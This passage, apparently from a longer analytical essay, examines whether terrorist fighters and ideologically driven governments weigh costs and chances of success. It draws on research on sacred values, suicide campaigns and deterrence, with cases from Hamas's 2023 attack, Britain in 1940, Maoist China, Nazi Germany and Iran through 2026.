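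If a fighter expects paradise, he gives up less by dying. Thin rationality does not require this belief to be true, although under Elster's broad theory its rationality depends on his evidence for it. If he thinks paradise is infinitely good, a one-in-a-million chance of a martyr's death is worth as much to him as a certain one, because a millionth of infinity is still infinity. He would then violate the continuity condition and have no reason to prefer a deadly mission to a fairly safe one. If he thinks paradise is very good but not infinitely so, he can still choose between missions.

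As with Weber's two kinds of action, changing the odds of success would help to show what motivates a volunteer. If volunteers learned that the attack would achieve nothing, those who wanted only the withdrawal would drop out, but those who felt bound by duty might go anyway.

### Devoted actors

The anthropologist Scott Atran believes that the likely risks and rewards have little influence on many of the most committed fighters. *The Devoted Actor* (Atran, 2016) describes people who will kill and die for a sacred value once it has become part of their identity.

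The theory combines sacred values with identity fusion, an idea developed by the psychologist William Swann and his colleagues. A fused person feels that he and his group are one, so he takes a threat to the group as a threat to himself. Researchers often measure fusion by asking people to choose among pictures in which a small circle for the person and a large circle for the group overlap to different degrees. Only people who choose complete overlap count as fused, because they think and behave differently from those who choose any other picture.

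Atran's main claim is that fusion and sacred values each make people more willing to sacrifice themselves, especially when the two occur together. *What Sustains Wars* describes a survey in two Moroccan neighbourhoods from which young men had joined jihadist groups. Only residents who held strict Islamic law sacred and were also fused with a close group of comrades were more willing than unwilling to make serious sacrifices for that law. They made up about a third of the sample. In later surveys, about a fifth of Gazans were devoted actors in January 2025, after 15 months of war. So were 49 percent of 613 Taiwanese reservists, emergency workers and others who would have to respond to an invasion.

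Two other surveys come closer to testing whether people care about results. In one, researchers asked 650 Israeli settlers in the West Bank how they would resist eviction. The settlers were willing to picket or block roads if they thought it would work, but their willingness to use violence depended on whether they thought it was right, and hardly at all on whether it would save their homes. This is close to Weber's idea of value-rational action, though people may also prefer to justify violence on moral grounds rather than tactical ones.

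In the other survey, more than 700 Palestinians judged whether it would be acceptable for a would-be bomber to put off his attack indefinitely. They disapproved more of a delay to save his whole family from being killed in retaliation than of a delay to look after his sick father. Atran concludes that they were thinking about obligations rather than consequences, because someone counting lives would have more readily excused the delay to save the family. But there is also a strategic reason to disapprove of that delay, because the enemy would have a reason to threaten more families if such threats could stop attacks.

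### Fighters on the Iraqi front

Civilians who answer a survey may never have to act on what they say, so *The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017) reports interviews with 56 men who were already fighting the Islamic State (ISIS) in northern Iraq. They were 19 Peshmerga, who serve Iraq's Kurdish regional government, 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen. All had fought at the village of Kudilah, where about 90 ISIS fighters faced several hundred opponents. More than half of the ISIS fighters died, including over a dozen in suicide attacks.

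The interviewers asked each man which of five things he would do for a value he held sacred: die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. The Peshmerga accepted an average of 2.6, the army Kurds 1.8 and the militiamen 1.7. Each man also had to choose between his sacred values and the groups he was fused with, by dragging a circle representing himself towards one or the other. Fifty-nine percent chose a value over their own family at least once, and these men accepted more of the five acts on average. When the researchers gave a similar choice to devoted actors in Spain, more than 77 percent of those whose closest group was their family chose the family.

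The men also rated the physical and "spiritual" strength of their own side and of ISIS by resizing two bodies on a tablet. They understood physical strength as numbers and weapons, and spiritual strength as conviction. The more they rated their own side above ISIS in spiritual strength, the more they were willing to do. Differences in rated physical strength did not reliably predict willingness, which Gómez and Atran take as evidence against the view that fighters weigh costs and benefits.

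That conclusion does not follow, because conviction affects who wins. A soldier deciding whether to hold a trench needs to know whether the men beside him will run, and may care about this more than about their rifles. In 2014 ISIS routed a much larger and better armed Iraqi army. A fighter who remembered this could rationally treat conviction as the better guide to his chances. The study also included only 56 men, so it could have missed a moderate effect of physical strength.

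The score mixes self-sacrifice with cruelty, so a man who would die for his homeland but never hurt a civilian might score only 1. In earlier interviews, in March 2015, Atran and his colleagues found that most of the 38 Kurds they questioned near the front would die and sacrifice their families for the Kurdish cause. Yet all but two of the fighters ruled out torture and suicide attacks, even to save Kurdistan.

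The front-line study offers some evidence that men act as they say they will. More than half of the fighters had battle wounds, and the wounded men said they were more willing to make sacrifices. But wounds also depend on luck and on where a commander sends his men, and being wounded might make a man more committed. The sample also left out people who had said they would fight and then deserted or stayed at home. The researchers interviewed captured ISIS fighters and members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a Kurdish militant group, but too few for statistical analysis.

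A stronger test would measure willingness before a war and then record who fights. Governments would value such a forecast. In 2022 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency admitted that he had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to resist Russia.

### Brain scans in Barcelona

Someone who says he would die for a value may be boasting. Some of the same researchers therefore looked for signs in the brain that people think about sacred values differently. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, recruited 30 Pakistani men in and around Barcelona who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. In a scanner, each man rated from 1 to 7 how willing he was to fight and die for six values he held sacred and six he did not. The average was 6.6 for sacred values and 3.8 for the others. When the value was sacred, the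 men answered faster and showed less activity in several brain regions that earlier studies had linked to self-control and to weighing the downsides of a choice.

These results could mean that the men were following a rule, or that they had weighed the costs long ago and no longer needed to think about them. A brain region associated with comparing the value of different options also became more active as the men's willingness to die for sacred values rose. This is consistent with the view that they were ranking outcomes and valued some very highly.

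Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, scanned 38 young men from Barcelona's Moroccan community, chosen from 535 survey participants because they were willing to support or take part in violence for jihadist causes. The left inferior frontal gyrus, a brain region, was more active for sacred values in these men, whereas the inferior frontal gyrus was less active in the Pakistani sample. The researchers interpreted less activity as a sign that the men were not weighing costs, and more activity as a sign that they were retrieving a rule. Neither result supports the theory much if opposite results can both count in its favour.

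The experiments that accompanied the scans are more informative. Half of the Moroccan men played a computer game in which three players with Spanish names threw them the ball only twice in 30 throws. Afterwards they were more willing to fight and die for values they did not hold sacred, but their ratings for sacred values did not change. After the Pakistani men read false reports that their community was less willing to fight and die than they were, they lowered their own ratings by about as much for sacred values as for others. Their commitment to fight was therefore partly conditional, even if they still held the values sacred.

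Neither study measured what anyone did outside the laboratory. According to Hamid and colleagues, their scans appear to rule out posturing, but a man whose brain responds differently to two kinds of question may still run away under fire.

### Britain in May 1940

In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran applies the theory to a whole country. In late May 1940, the German army had trapped Britain's troops near Dunkirk, and British estimates of how many could escape ranged from 30,000 to 50,000. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wanted to explore peace terms. When the War Cabinet decided not to negotiate, it did not yet know that more than 330,000 Allied troops would get away. Atran argues that a rational government would have followed France and sought terms. In his view, Britain fought on because its people were fused with their nation and its liberal values. He quotes R. V. Jones, a wartime head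 of scientific intelligence, who recalled that anyone in his right mind would have made a deal with Hitler, "but we had no thought of it".

Atran mentions a rival explanation, that nobody could trust Hitler to keep a deal, but does not examine it in detail. The political scientist Dan Reiter defends this explanation in *How Wars End* (2009). Hitler had broken the Munich agreement within six months of signing it, and Britain could not have made him respect a new one after giving up its fleet. This is a commitment problem, and it can make fighting rational even when the odds are poor. Suppose the cabinet gave Britain a 20 percent chance of staying independent if it fought on, and a 5 percent chance if it signed a treaty. Fighting on would have been rational if the cabinet valued independence enough for the better chance of keeping it to outweigh the expected losses from the war.

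The cabinet records mostly support Reiter. On 27 May Churchill said that it would be one thing if Hitler would settle for Germany's former colonies and control of central Europe, but that he was unlikely to offer this. The next day he argued that if Britain had to seek peace later, the terms would be no worse than those available now. He also told a wider group of ministers that Germany would demand the fleet and naval bases and turn Britain into a slave state, and that Britain's story should end only when each of them lay "choking in his own blood upon the ground". So Churchill gave instrumental reasons for fighting as well as heroic ones, and he did not rule out every trade.

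Atran's comparisons are also weaker than they look. France had lost most of its army and had no Channel to protect it, so its leaders could have valued independence as much as Britain's did and still seen less chance of keeping it. The Soviet Union, his other example of a country that fought on, could expect only enslavement or annihilation from Hitler, so it had nothing to negotiate. Atran himself says the framework does not directly try to model leaders' decisions.

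The theory may do better at explaining why the public accepted the decision. The chiefs of staff told the cabinet that Germany had most of the advantages, but that the outcome depended on whether British morale could make up for them, and they believed it could. If ordinary people were willing to suffer regardless of the odds, their willingness improved the odds the cabinet was weighing.

### What suicide attacks achieve

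*The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003), by the political scientist Robert Pape, is the best-known account of how organisations make such calculations. Pape collected data on 188 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001 and found that 179 belonged to organised campaigns. Most of the campaigns aimed to make a democracy withdraw its forces from land that the attackers considered their homeland. The Tamil Tigers, a largely secular group that wanted a separate state in Sri Lanka, carried out the most attacks. Leaders often stopped campaigns when they won concessions or thought that a pause would help them, which suggests that the attacks were not outbursts of fanaticism.

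Pape also argued that suicide attacks had spread because they worked. By his count, six of the 11 completed campaigns led to significant concessions. Some of these are doubtful. He included Israel's withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 and 1995, but Israel had already agreed in 1993 to begin handing over territory. Still, leaders who believed the attacks had forced Israel out could rationally order more.

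Scott Ashworth and three colleagues objected in 2008 that Pape had studied only cases in which suicide attacks occurred. Suppose 19 out of 20 suicide campaigns are against democracies that occupy foreign land. If there have been only 20 such occupations, nearly all led to suicide attacks. If there have been 400, fewer than one in 20 did, and the attacks might be no more common under occupation than elsewhere. Pape's list of attacks would look the same in both cases. Pape replied that his later book, *Dying to Win* (2005), also examined occupations without suicide attacks. The objection is serious for the claim that occupation causes suicide attacks, but it does not affect the finding that nearly all the attacks belonged to organised campaigns.

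### Political goals or comradeship

Max Abrahms, another political scientist, doubts that these organisations are pursuing their political goals at all. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), he examined 28 groups that the US government had listed as terrorist organisations. They had 42 political goals between them and achieved three, or 7 percent. The groups that succeeded mostly attacked military targets rather than civilians.

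As with states that start wars, a low success rate does not make a group irrational, because its alternatives may be worse. Abrahms therefore added other evidence in *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008). He argued that terrorist groups seldom turn to peaceful politics when they have the chance, reject offers of major concessions, and often fight rival groups with the same political programme, and that many continue after their original grievance has disappeared. He concluded that people join mainly for comradeship and that the groups act to preserve themselves as communities.

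Atran's work supports the claim about joining. He writes that about three in four people who join the jihadist movement do so with friends, and about one in five through their families. The ISIS prisoners he met knew little about the Quran beyond what they had heard in propaganda. But recruits do not set the organisation's goals, so their reasons for joining do not show what its leaders want.

Some of the behaviour that puzzled Abrahms can also serve political ends. In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter describe several ways violence can help a group without forcing the enemy to give in. A group may attack to provoke a government into reprisals that turn people against it, or to spoil peace talks by making the other side distrust moderates. It may also attack to outbid its rivals by showing the public that it is more determined to defend their cause. Outbidding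 helps explain why groups with the same programme treat each other as enemies, since they compete for the same recruits and money.

These replies do not explain why a group would carry on after getting what it said it wanted. If Abrahms is right, such groups value their own survival more than their political programme, which is evidence against a thick theory in which terrorists seek political change. But a group that consistently does what keeps its members together is still thinly rational.

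### Why calculating leaders want zealots

Any secret organisation risks a member selling its plans to an enemy. The economist Eli Berman and the political scientist David Laitin argue in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* (2008) that strict religious groups are good at preventing this. Suppose a group gives a member schooling, medical care and other help worth 50 to him, all of which he would lose if he informed. He will stay loyal as long as the enemy offers him less than 50. The enemy will pay more to save a more valuable target, so a group that provides more can trust its members with attacks on more valuable targets.

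Strict rules, such as requiring years of religious study or banning ordinary pleasures and careers, help a group by driving away people with good prospects elsewhere, who would find it easiest to leave or inform. Berman and Laitin found that religious groups that provided social services, such as Hamas and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, carried out deadlier attacks than other groups and were more likely to use suicide attacks. On this account, the groups are deadly because of how they are organised, and their members need not have an unusual desire for paradise.

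Walter makes a similar argument about rebels in *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars* (2017). An extreme ideology attracts recruits who will fight longer for less pay. It can also reassure supporters who fear that a rebel leader will become corrupt or betray the cause once in power, because a leader who has demanded great sacrifices for a strict creed will find it harder to abandon that creed. Even a leader with moderate views may therefore gain by adopting an extreme programme, though he may lose foreign support and find it harder to negotiate.

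If Walter is right, an extreme programme is weak evidence of what a group's leaders want. But leaders who recruit zealots also have to retain them. One ISIS fighter told Atran's team that he would no longer trust the holy warriors if they compromised on Islamic law. Leaders with followers like him may have to act as if they share their followers' sacred values, whether or not they do.

### Hamas's decision to attack in 2023

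Captured documents give an unusually close view of how Hamas's leaders planned the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel. In January 2024 Israeli soldiers found a computer in an underground command centre in Gaza with minutes of ten secret meetings, held between January 2022 and August 2023. *Secret Documents Show Hamas Tried to Persuade Iran* (Bergman, Rasgon and Kingsley, *The New York Times*, 2024) describes the minutes, which the reporters checked with a Hamas member and others who knew the group. According to the minutes, Iran knew something of the plan. Iran denies this and calls such documents fabricated.

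Hamas had long wanted to destroy Israel. According to the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *Hamas' strategy to destroy Israel*, Hamas's leaders came to believe after a short war in May 2021 that they could do it. A group that maximises expected utility would behave this way, becoming more willing to attack when it thinks success is more likely, even though its goals stay the same.

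Hamas's leaders planned their attack on Israel patiently, which they would have had no reason to do if they did not care about the odds of success. They were ready in the autumn of 2022 but postponed the attack and spent the following months seeking help from Iran and Hezbollah. For two years they avoided major clashes with Israel so that it would think they wanted calm. The Jerusalem Post reports that they even stood aside while Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad, although this made them look weak. In May 2023 they decided to attack before the end of the year because Israel was developing a laser that could destroy their rockets more efficiently.

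Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas in Gaza, hoped that the 7 October attack would start a regional war and cause Israel to collapse. Hamas's leaders also had narrower aims of resisting Israel's growing control of the West Bank and the Al-Aqsa compound, and stopping Saudi Arabia from normalising relations with Israel. The Wall Street Journal's *Hamas Wanted to Torpedo Israel-Saudi Deal With Oct. 7 Attacks* quotes minutes from 2 October 2023 in which Sinwar called for an "extraordinary act" to derail the Saudi talks. Kydd and Walter call the use of violence to derail such talks "spoiling".

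*Yahya Sinwar's Plan for the Invasion of Israel* (2026), from the Amit Terrorism and Intelligence Research Institute, describes two documents in which Sinwar had set out his expectations in August 2022. He expected the invasion to set off a chain reaction, with Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, Arab citizens of Israel and Hezbollah joining in. He thought his forces would have six to ten hours to establish themselves before Israel recovered. He also thought Israel might even use a nuclear bomb, and called the campaign "a battle of life or death". He was still thinking about how to succeed, even though that language could suggest he would accept any loss. He expected surprise to throw Israel into chaos first, and planned for crowds of civilians to return to the villages as a precaution.

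The attackers killed roughly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Hezbollah began firing rockets only the next day, Iran did not strike Israel directly for months, and the uprisings Sinwar expected did not happen. Israel's response had killed more than 53,000 Palestinians by May 2025, according to Gaza's health authorities, and left the territory in ruins. It had also killed Sinwar and most of Hamas's other top leaders. The Saudi talks stopped. Hamas survived, and CTC Sentinel (2025) described its capabilities as "degraded yet durable".

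Whether attacking was sensible depends on which aim mattered most to the leaders. If it was Israel's collapse, they relied on help they had good reason to doubt. An Iranian commander had told them that Iran and Hezbollah supported the plan in principle but needed more time, and both allies had made clear they did not want an all-out war. In August 2023 the leaders accepted that they might have to attack alone. If the main aim was to stop the Saudi deal, they did not need allies, and they succeeded. The published accounts of the minutes do not show how the leaders ranked these aims.

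The ten sets of minutes also don't show how much the leaders cared about the harm to Gaza. Civilian suffering comes up only once, when Sinwar briefly says that a major attack would probably require sacrifices. The leaders may have given civilian lives little weight, expected a quick victory, or discussed the matter elsewhere.

Most of the men who crossed the border had little chance to judge whether the attack would help the Palestinians. In June 2022, the leaders decided to keep their plans from many lower-ranking fighters until several hours before the attack. Sinwar's plan, written two months later, called for 10,000 fighters and specified that none of them should know its overall objective. The men may have gone out of devotion, obedience, hatred or hope of paradise.

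## Governments with religious or ideological aims

Hamas's leaders wanted to destroy Israel and spent two years trying to improve their chances. Many officials and scholars have doubted that a government with aims like these would be so patient. The doubt matters more when the government may soon have nuclear weapons, because other states then have to decide whether they can tolerate that. Their answer should depend on how the ideology affects the government's decisions.

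### Goals, beliefs and justifications

An ideology can set a government's goals, such as spreading a revolution or clearing a territory of its inhabitants. It can also shape a government's beliefs. A Marxist cabinet, for example, may have the same goals as other cabinets but expect workers abroad to rise up in its support. Leaders may also use an ideology to justify choices they made for other reasons, as when a king goes to war for a port but calls the war a crusade.

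A rival needs to respond differently to each. The king will give up his crusade if the port becomes too expensive. The Marxist cabinet may back down once it learns that the workers will not support it. A government that wants to empty a territory of its people will stop only if continuing would make it lose something it values more, or if it is unable to continue.

Speeches are poor evidence of which role an ideology plays, since the same speech could express a goal, a belief or an excuse. Secret sacrifices are better evidence. A government that secretly harms its own army or economy for an ideological end probably wants that end for its own sake. If the ideology shapes its beliefs, its confidential forecasts should be biased toward what the ideology predicts, and its policy should change as events prove them wrong. If the ideology is an excuse, we should expect leaders to reinterpret or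 ignore it whenever it gets in their way. Iran's leaders called for the destruction of Israel in the 1980s while secretly buying Israeli weapons, a trade that Owen describes in *Trump is walking into a holy war*. Their hostility may have been sincere, but they put getting weapons ahead of it.

Leaders who invoke a religious belief only to justify their rule may still have to act on it. In *Paradoxes of Iranian Messianic Politics*, Shahi argues that Iran's government uses the expected return of a saviour to legitimize its rule but cannot control how ordinary believers interpret the idea.

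### The argument that some governments cannot be deterred

According to one argument, some governments value a religious or ideological goal above their own survival. Deterrence would fail against them because it threatens only their survival.

A government that values its faith above its survival can still be deterred, because it usually has to survive to advance that faith. Suppose a government values its survival at 1 and the triumph of its faith at 10. It thinks a nuclear attack would have a 5 percent chance of bringing about the triumph and would certainly lead to its own destruction, so the attack is worth 0.5. If it holds back, it survives and still has, say, a 5 percent chance of triumph by slower means, which is worth 1.5 in all. The threat of retaliation therefore deters this government even though it values the triumph of its faith ten times as much as its survival. It would attack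 only if it also believed that attacking raised the chance of triumph by more than ten percentage points.

In *On the chances "MAD" would deter Iran from using nukes*, published in August 2006, the historian Bernard Lewis asked whether mutual assured destruction, the knowledge that each side would destroy the other in return, would restrain a nuclear-armed Iran. Most Shia Muslims expect the Hidden Imam, the last of a line of successors to Muhammad, to return at the end of time. Lewis thought that Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and his followers believed the final struggle had already begun. In their view, there would be general destruction anyway, and all that would matter was who went to heaven. For people who think like this, Lewis wrote in a passage that Israel National News quotes, mutual assured destruction "is not a constraint; it is an inducement."

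This version is stronger than the basic argument. If a leader expects everyone to die soon whatever he does, a threat to kill them takes nothing away from him, even if he loves life. If he also expects God to reward the dead, he has a reason to welcome the attack.

Lewis noted that Ahmadinejad had promised to answer an American offer by 22 August, when many Muslims would commemorate Muhammad's night journey to heaven. He suggested that the date might suit an apocalyptic attack on Israel. On 22 August, Iran gave the United Nations a diplomatic answer that Perkovich (2006) summed up as "No, for now". But Lewis had called an attack far from certain, and the columnist Trudy Rubin pointed out in *An offer Iran can't refuse* that Iran was years away from having a nuclear weapon. The lack of an attack that day was therefore a poor test of how a nuclear-armed Iran would behave.

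In *Occultation in Perpetuum*, a report for the US Defense Department, Maghen (2007) of Bar-Ilan University in Israel disputes the theology. He argues that Iran's form of Shia Islam became "the most resolutely anti-messianic movement in Islam". After the last imam disappeared in 873, religious scholars put off his return to the end of history, condemned people who said it was near, and took over his authority. Iran's clerics rule in his absence, so they would lose their position if he came back. Ahmadinejad did spend $17 million of public money on a mosque beside the well from which some believers expect the imam to emerge, but building a mosque risks far less than fighting a nuclear war. The American Conservative's *Myth of the "Martyr State"* also cites the Iran analyst Mehdi Khalaji's view that Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, controlled foreign policy, rather than Ahmadinejad.

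Maghen's reply addresses the belief that the end is near, but not the reward for martyrs. He acknowledges that the Shia tradition of martyrdom might weaken deterrence, and he worries that Iran could conceal its role in an attack by having an armed group deliver the bomb. He also reports that Khamenei answered the charge of unpredictability by arguing that sacred law binds Iran's leaders, whereas secular leaders can decide whatever they like, including to annihilate hundreds of thousands of people. A leader who follows a fixed rule is predictable, but that is reassuring only if the rule forbids the attack. The religious ruling that Maghen cites permitted the use of nuclear weapons in very limited circumstances.

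An Israeli ambassador in Washington said that some Israeli experts thought Iran's leaders might sacrifice half of all Iranians to eradicate Israel. Andrew Grotto, a national security analyst, examined the evidence for such claims in *Is Iran a Martyr State?* (2009) and found that they had become accepted through repetition. In a passage quoted in *How Bad Arguments About Iran Spread* (Scoblete, 2013), he replied that no government in history had knowingly brought about its own destruction. That record puts the burden of proof on those who think Iran would be the first, but it can't prove them wrong. Suppose 300 governments have had the chance to destroy themselves for a cause and none has. Even if the true rate were 1 percent, which is a high risk when the result would be a nuclear war, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no cases among the 300.

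Waltz (2012) went much further in *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, arguing that a nuclear-armed Iran would make the Middle East more stable. He thought Iran's policymakers were "perfectly sane ayatollahs" who wanted to survive. His evidence was that Iran had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, but had not tried, presumably because it feared the American response. This is evidence about conduct rather than speeches, but it concerns one decision under one set of conditions, and Iran did close the strait in 2026.

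### China after its first bomb

Waltz also cited Maoist China, which had once frightened American officials for similar reasons. Mao Zedong said in Moscow in November 1957 that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action against China's nuclear programme.

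China under Mao was cautious with nuclear weapons despite its extreme ideology at home. It tested its first bomb in October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. For decades it kept a far smaller arsenal than either superpower. It stayed cautious even during the Cultural Revolution, when Mao's followers across the country persecuted teachers and officials whom they considered insufficiently revolutionary.

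Waltz's description of China as "much less bellicose" after 1964 is nevertheless too generous. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island, although the Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons. Later that year Soviet officials hinted at a nuclear strike. China's leaders agreed to border talks, and in October most of them left Beijing in case of an attack. They took risks that a more cautious government would have avoided, but they also responded to a threat to their survival.

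Mao's remark in Moscow may have been bargaining. In 1957 China could not retaliate against a nuclear attack, and American leaders had already threatened it with one. A leader in that position has good reason to say he isn't afraid, whether or not he means it.

China is only one case, and Mao did not promise paradise to people killed in a war. But a prediction of a Chinese nuclear war based on his 1957 speech would have been wrong, which is a reason to be wary of predicting an Iranian one from Ahmadinejad's speech.

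### Nazi Germany

Adolf Hitler's government is the strongest evidence that ideological rulers can mean what they say. Hitler wrote in the 1920s that Germany must conquer land in the east and that history was a struggle between races, and he later acted on both ideas. In November 1941 the official in charge of the occupied Baltic states asked his ministry in Berlin whether he should kill all the Jews there regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled workers. The ministry replied in December that economic considerations should in principle be disregarded. Both letters were secret and the policy hurt the German war effort, so the policy is hard to explain unless killing Jews was itself a goal.

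This goal was monstrous, but Hitler still cared about the consequences of pursuing it. For most of 1941 his navy wanted to attack American ships that were helping Britain, but the risk of war with the United States deterred him for a time. He repeatedly refused the navy's requests because he wanted to keep the United States out of the war until he had beaten the Soviet Union.

Hitler was also unusually willing to gamble. When Hermann Göring urged him in August 1939 to stop risking everything, he reportedly answered that he had done so all his life. This fits Fearon's suggestion that Hitler may have been one of the few leaders whose taste for risk ruled out a settlement. But he also had a strategic reason to hurry. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its lead in armaments would shrink after that. A leader who merely tolerates risk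 might attack early for the same reason, like the declining state in the two-year example. But Germany's decline threatened it mainly because Hitler wanted an empire, and he could have accepted losing the lead if he had been content with Germany's borders.

On 11 December 1941, four days after Pearl Harbor, Hitler declared war on the United States. His army had just stalled outside Moscow. Germany's pact with Japan required it to help only if Japan was attacked, and Japan had attacked first. The journalist and historian Sebastian Haffner could find no rational explanation for the decision.

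Ian Kershaw, in *Fateful Choices* (2007), finds Hitler's declaration of war on the United States much less puzzling from Hitler's point of view. American warships were already escorting convoys and had orders to fire on German submarines, and Hitler expected war with the United States before long anyway. If Japan tied down the Americans in the Pacific, Germany might finish the war in the east before American forces could reach Europe. Germany had therefore promised Japan in advance that it would join in, and on 11 December 1941 Germany, Japan and Italy agreed not to make a separate peace. Gerhard Weinberg adds that Hitler had long planned to fight the United States but lacked a big enough navy, which Japan had.

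Brendan Simms and Charlie Laderman, in *Hitler's American Gamble* (2021), stress the uncertainty of the four days between Pearl Harbor and Hitler's declaration of war on the United States. Roosevelt had asked Congress for war with Japan only, and British officials feared that American supplies would go to the Pacific. If Hitler had waited, the United States might not have gone to war with Germany for some time.

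The decision depends heavily on how likely Hitler thought war with the United States was. If he put the chance at 95 percent, he lost little by declaring war first, and he freed his submarines to attack along the American coast. If he put it at 50 percent, he gave up an even chance of keeping the world's largest economy out of the European war. His ideology raised his estimate. As Adam Tooze shows in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), Hitler believed that a Jewish conspiracy controlled Roosevelt and that nothing he did could therefore reduce American hostility. In January 1942 he told the Japanese ambassador that he did not yet know how to defeat the United States. The declaration can pass the test of thin rationality, but it fails Elster's broad test because much of it rested on a conspiracy theory that Hitler never checked.

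Near the end of the war, Hitler came closer to the leader that Lewis feared. In March 1945 he ordered the destruction of Germany's own bridges, factories and power stations. By then he had no prospect of surviving defeat, so the Allies could hardly threaten him with anything worse. Many officials and officers did not carry out the order.

### Iran from 1980 to 2025

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, a year and a half after the revolution that brought Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini to power. By the end of May 1982, the Iranians had recaptured the port of Khorramshahr and most of their lost territory. Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, offered a ceasefire and announced a withdrawal. Khomeini's government instead demanded Saddam's removal and reparations, and in July sent forces into Iraq. The war lasted six more years, killed hundreds of thousands of people and ended with the border roughly where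 it had been.

Ideology played all three roles when Iran invaded Iraq in 1982. Khomeini wanted an Islamic government in Baghdad, and his supporters said that the road to Jerusalem ran through the Iraqi holy city of Karbala. Many of them expected Iraq's Shia majority to welcome the invaders, but most Iraqi Shia soldiers went on fighting for Iraq. Clerics reinterpreted religious rules on war between Muslims to permit attacks that the rules seemed to forbid. The Revolutionary Guards, the force Khomeini created to protect the revolution, still call the conflict the "Imposed War" and the "Sacred Defense". Annie Tracy Samuel examines these names in a study of how the Guards remember the war.

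Iran also had an ordinary strategic case for continuing the war. Saddam had signed a border treaty with Iran in 1975 and renounced it just before he invaded. Iran had reason to think he would rebuild his army and try again, which is a commitment problem. Several insiders later said that Khomeini had doubted the wisdom of crossing the border until his commanders argued that Iran needed Iraqi land to force a lasting settlement. These accounts spare Khomeini the blame, so they deserve some suspicion. The demand for Saddam's removal fits both the religious and the strategic explanations, since Khomeini saw him as an enemy of the faith and he had broken a treaty.

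The ceasefire of 1988 is more revealing. In January Khomeini ruled that preserving the Islamic state took priority even over prayer, fasting and the pilgrimage to Mecca. In the spring and summer Iraqi forces, using chemical weapons, retook much of the ground they had lost. In July an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. That month Khomeini sent officials a secret letter relaying what the Guards' commander, Mohsen Rezaei, had written to him. Rezaei saw no prospect of victory for five years, and said that going on the offensive after that would require thousands of new tanks and guns, hundreds of aircraft and even atomic weapons. The former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani published Khomeini's letter in 2006. Khomeini accepted the ceasefire and compared the decision to drinking poison. He envied the martyrs, and Owen quotes him as lamenting, "Unhappy am I that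 I still survive."

Khomeini behaved like the admiral who will fight at a 30 percent chance of success but not at 3 percent. He valued victory enough to fight for six years, but gave up on it when his own commander told him it was out of reach and the state was in danger. That contradicts the premise that Iran's rulers put their religious ends above survival, and his January ruling had in effect made the state's survival a religious end.

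His successors fought their enemies mostly at a distance. According to Vali Nasr's account, as described in Lawfare, the Guards extended "Sacred Defense" into "Forward Defense", working through Hezbollah and other allied groups to deter the United States and Israel and to win concessions. In 1998, after the Taliban killed Iranian diplomats in Afghanistan, Iran massed troops on the border but did not invade. In January 2020, the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, the commander of the Guards' foreign operations. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Iraq after warning the Iraqi government, and no Americans died. In April 2024, after Israel bombed its consulate in Damascus, Iran attacked Israel directly with more than 300 drones and missiles. It attacked Israel directly again that October.

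Iran's leaders also revised their views on their nuclear programme as conditions changed. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) examines how they used their ability to build a bomb while not building one. At first they advertised this ability, which seems to have discouraged a stronger American response to attacks by Iran's allies. As Iran's other defences weakened during 2024, they concluded that advertising it might invite an attack. A government whose creed fixed its beliefs would have been slower to recognise that risk.

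In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, and the United States joined the war by striking nuclear sites. According to the Washington Institute, predictions of massive retaliation and hundreds or even thousands of American casualties proved wrong. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, but again gave advance warning. Iran may have held back partly because Israel had destroyed many of its missile launchers, but a government that wanted to kill as many Americans as it could would not have sent a warning.

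An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) argued that punishing Iran does not make its leaders more moderate, because each blow confirms their belief that they can't trust the West. This claim about ideology's effect on beliefs is hard to test with the 2025 war. Dialogue Initiatives' *The Limits of Coercion* notes that Israel and the United States attacked while Iran was negotiating, and even leaders with no revolutionary creed would have trusted the Americans less after that. To show that the creed was responsible, one would need a case in which the West made a sacrifice to keep its word and Iran's leaders still distrusted it as much as before.

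### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Ali Khamenei and many of his closest associates. Two and a half weeks later they killed Ali Larijani, another of the country's most powerful men (*The Iranian Regime in Wartime Transformation*, Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026). Khamenei's son Mojtaba, wounded in the first strike, became supreme leader. The White House expected the war to last a few weeks.

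CSIS's *Why Decapitation Will Not Solve the United States' Iran Problem* lists the possibility that Khamenei's successors would become more pliable to save themselves, but describes significant improvement as doubtful. Iran's new leaders instead widened the war and closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the White House expressed confusion at their "crazy" behaviour.

Cole Bucy, a former CIA analyst, thinks the behaviour is coherent. In *Tehran is a Different Beast Now*, Bucy (2026) argues that the killings persuaded the surviving leaders that they are "dead men walking". Power has moved to military hardliners around Mojtaba Khamenei, who are no longer restrained by his father's caution and see little to gain from being careful. In their view, the regime can survive only by making the war harmful enough to the United States and its partners that they stop threatening its existence, even if this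 brings the regime close to collapse.

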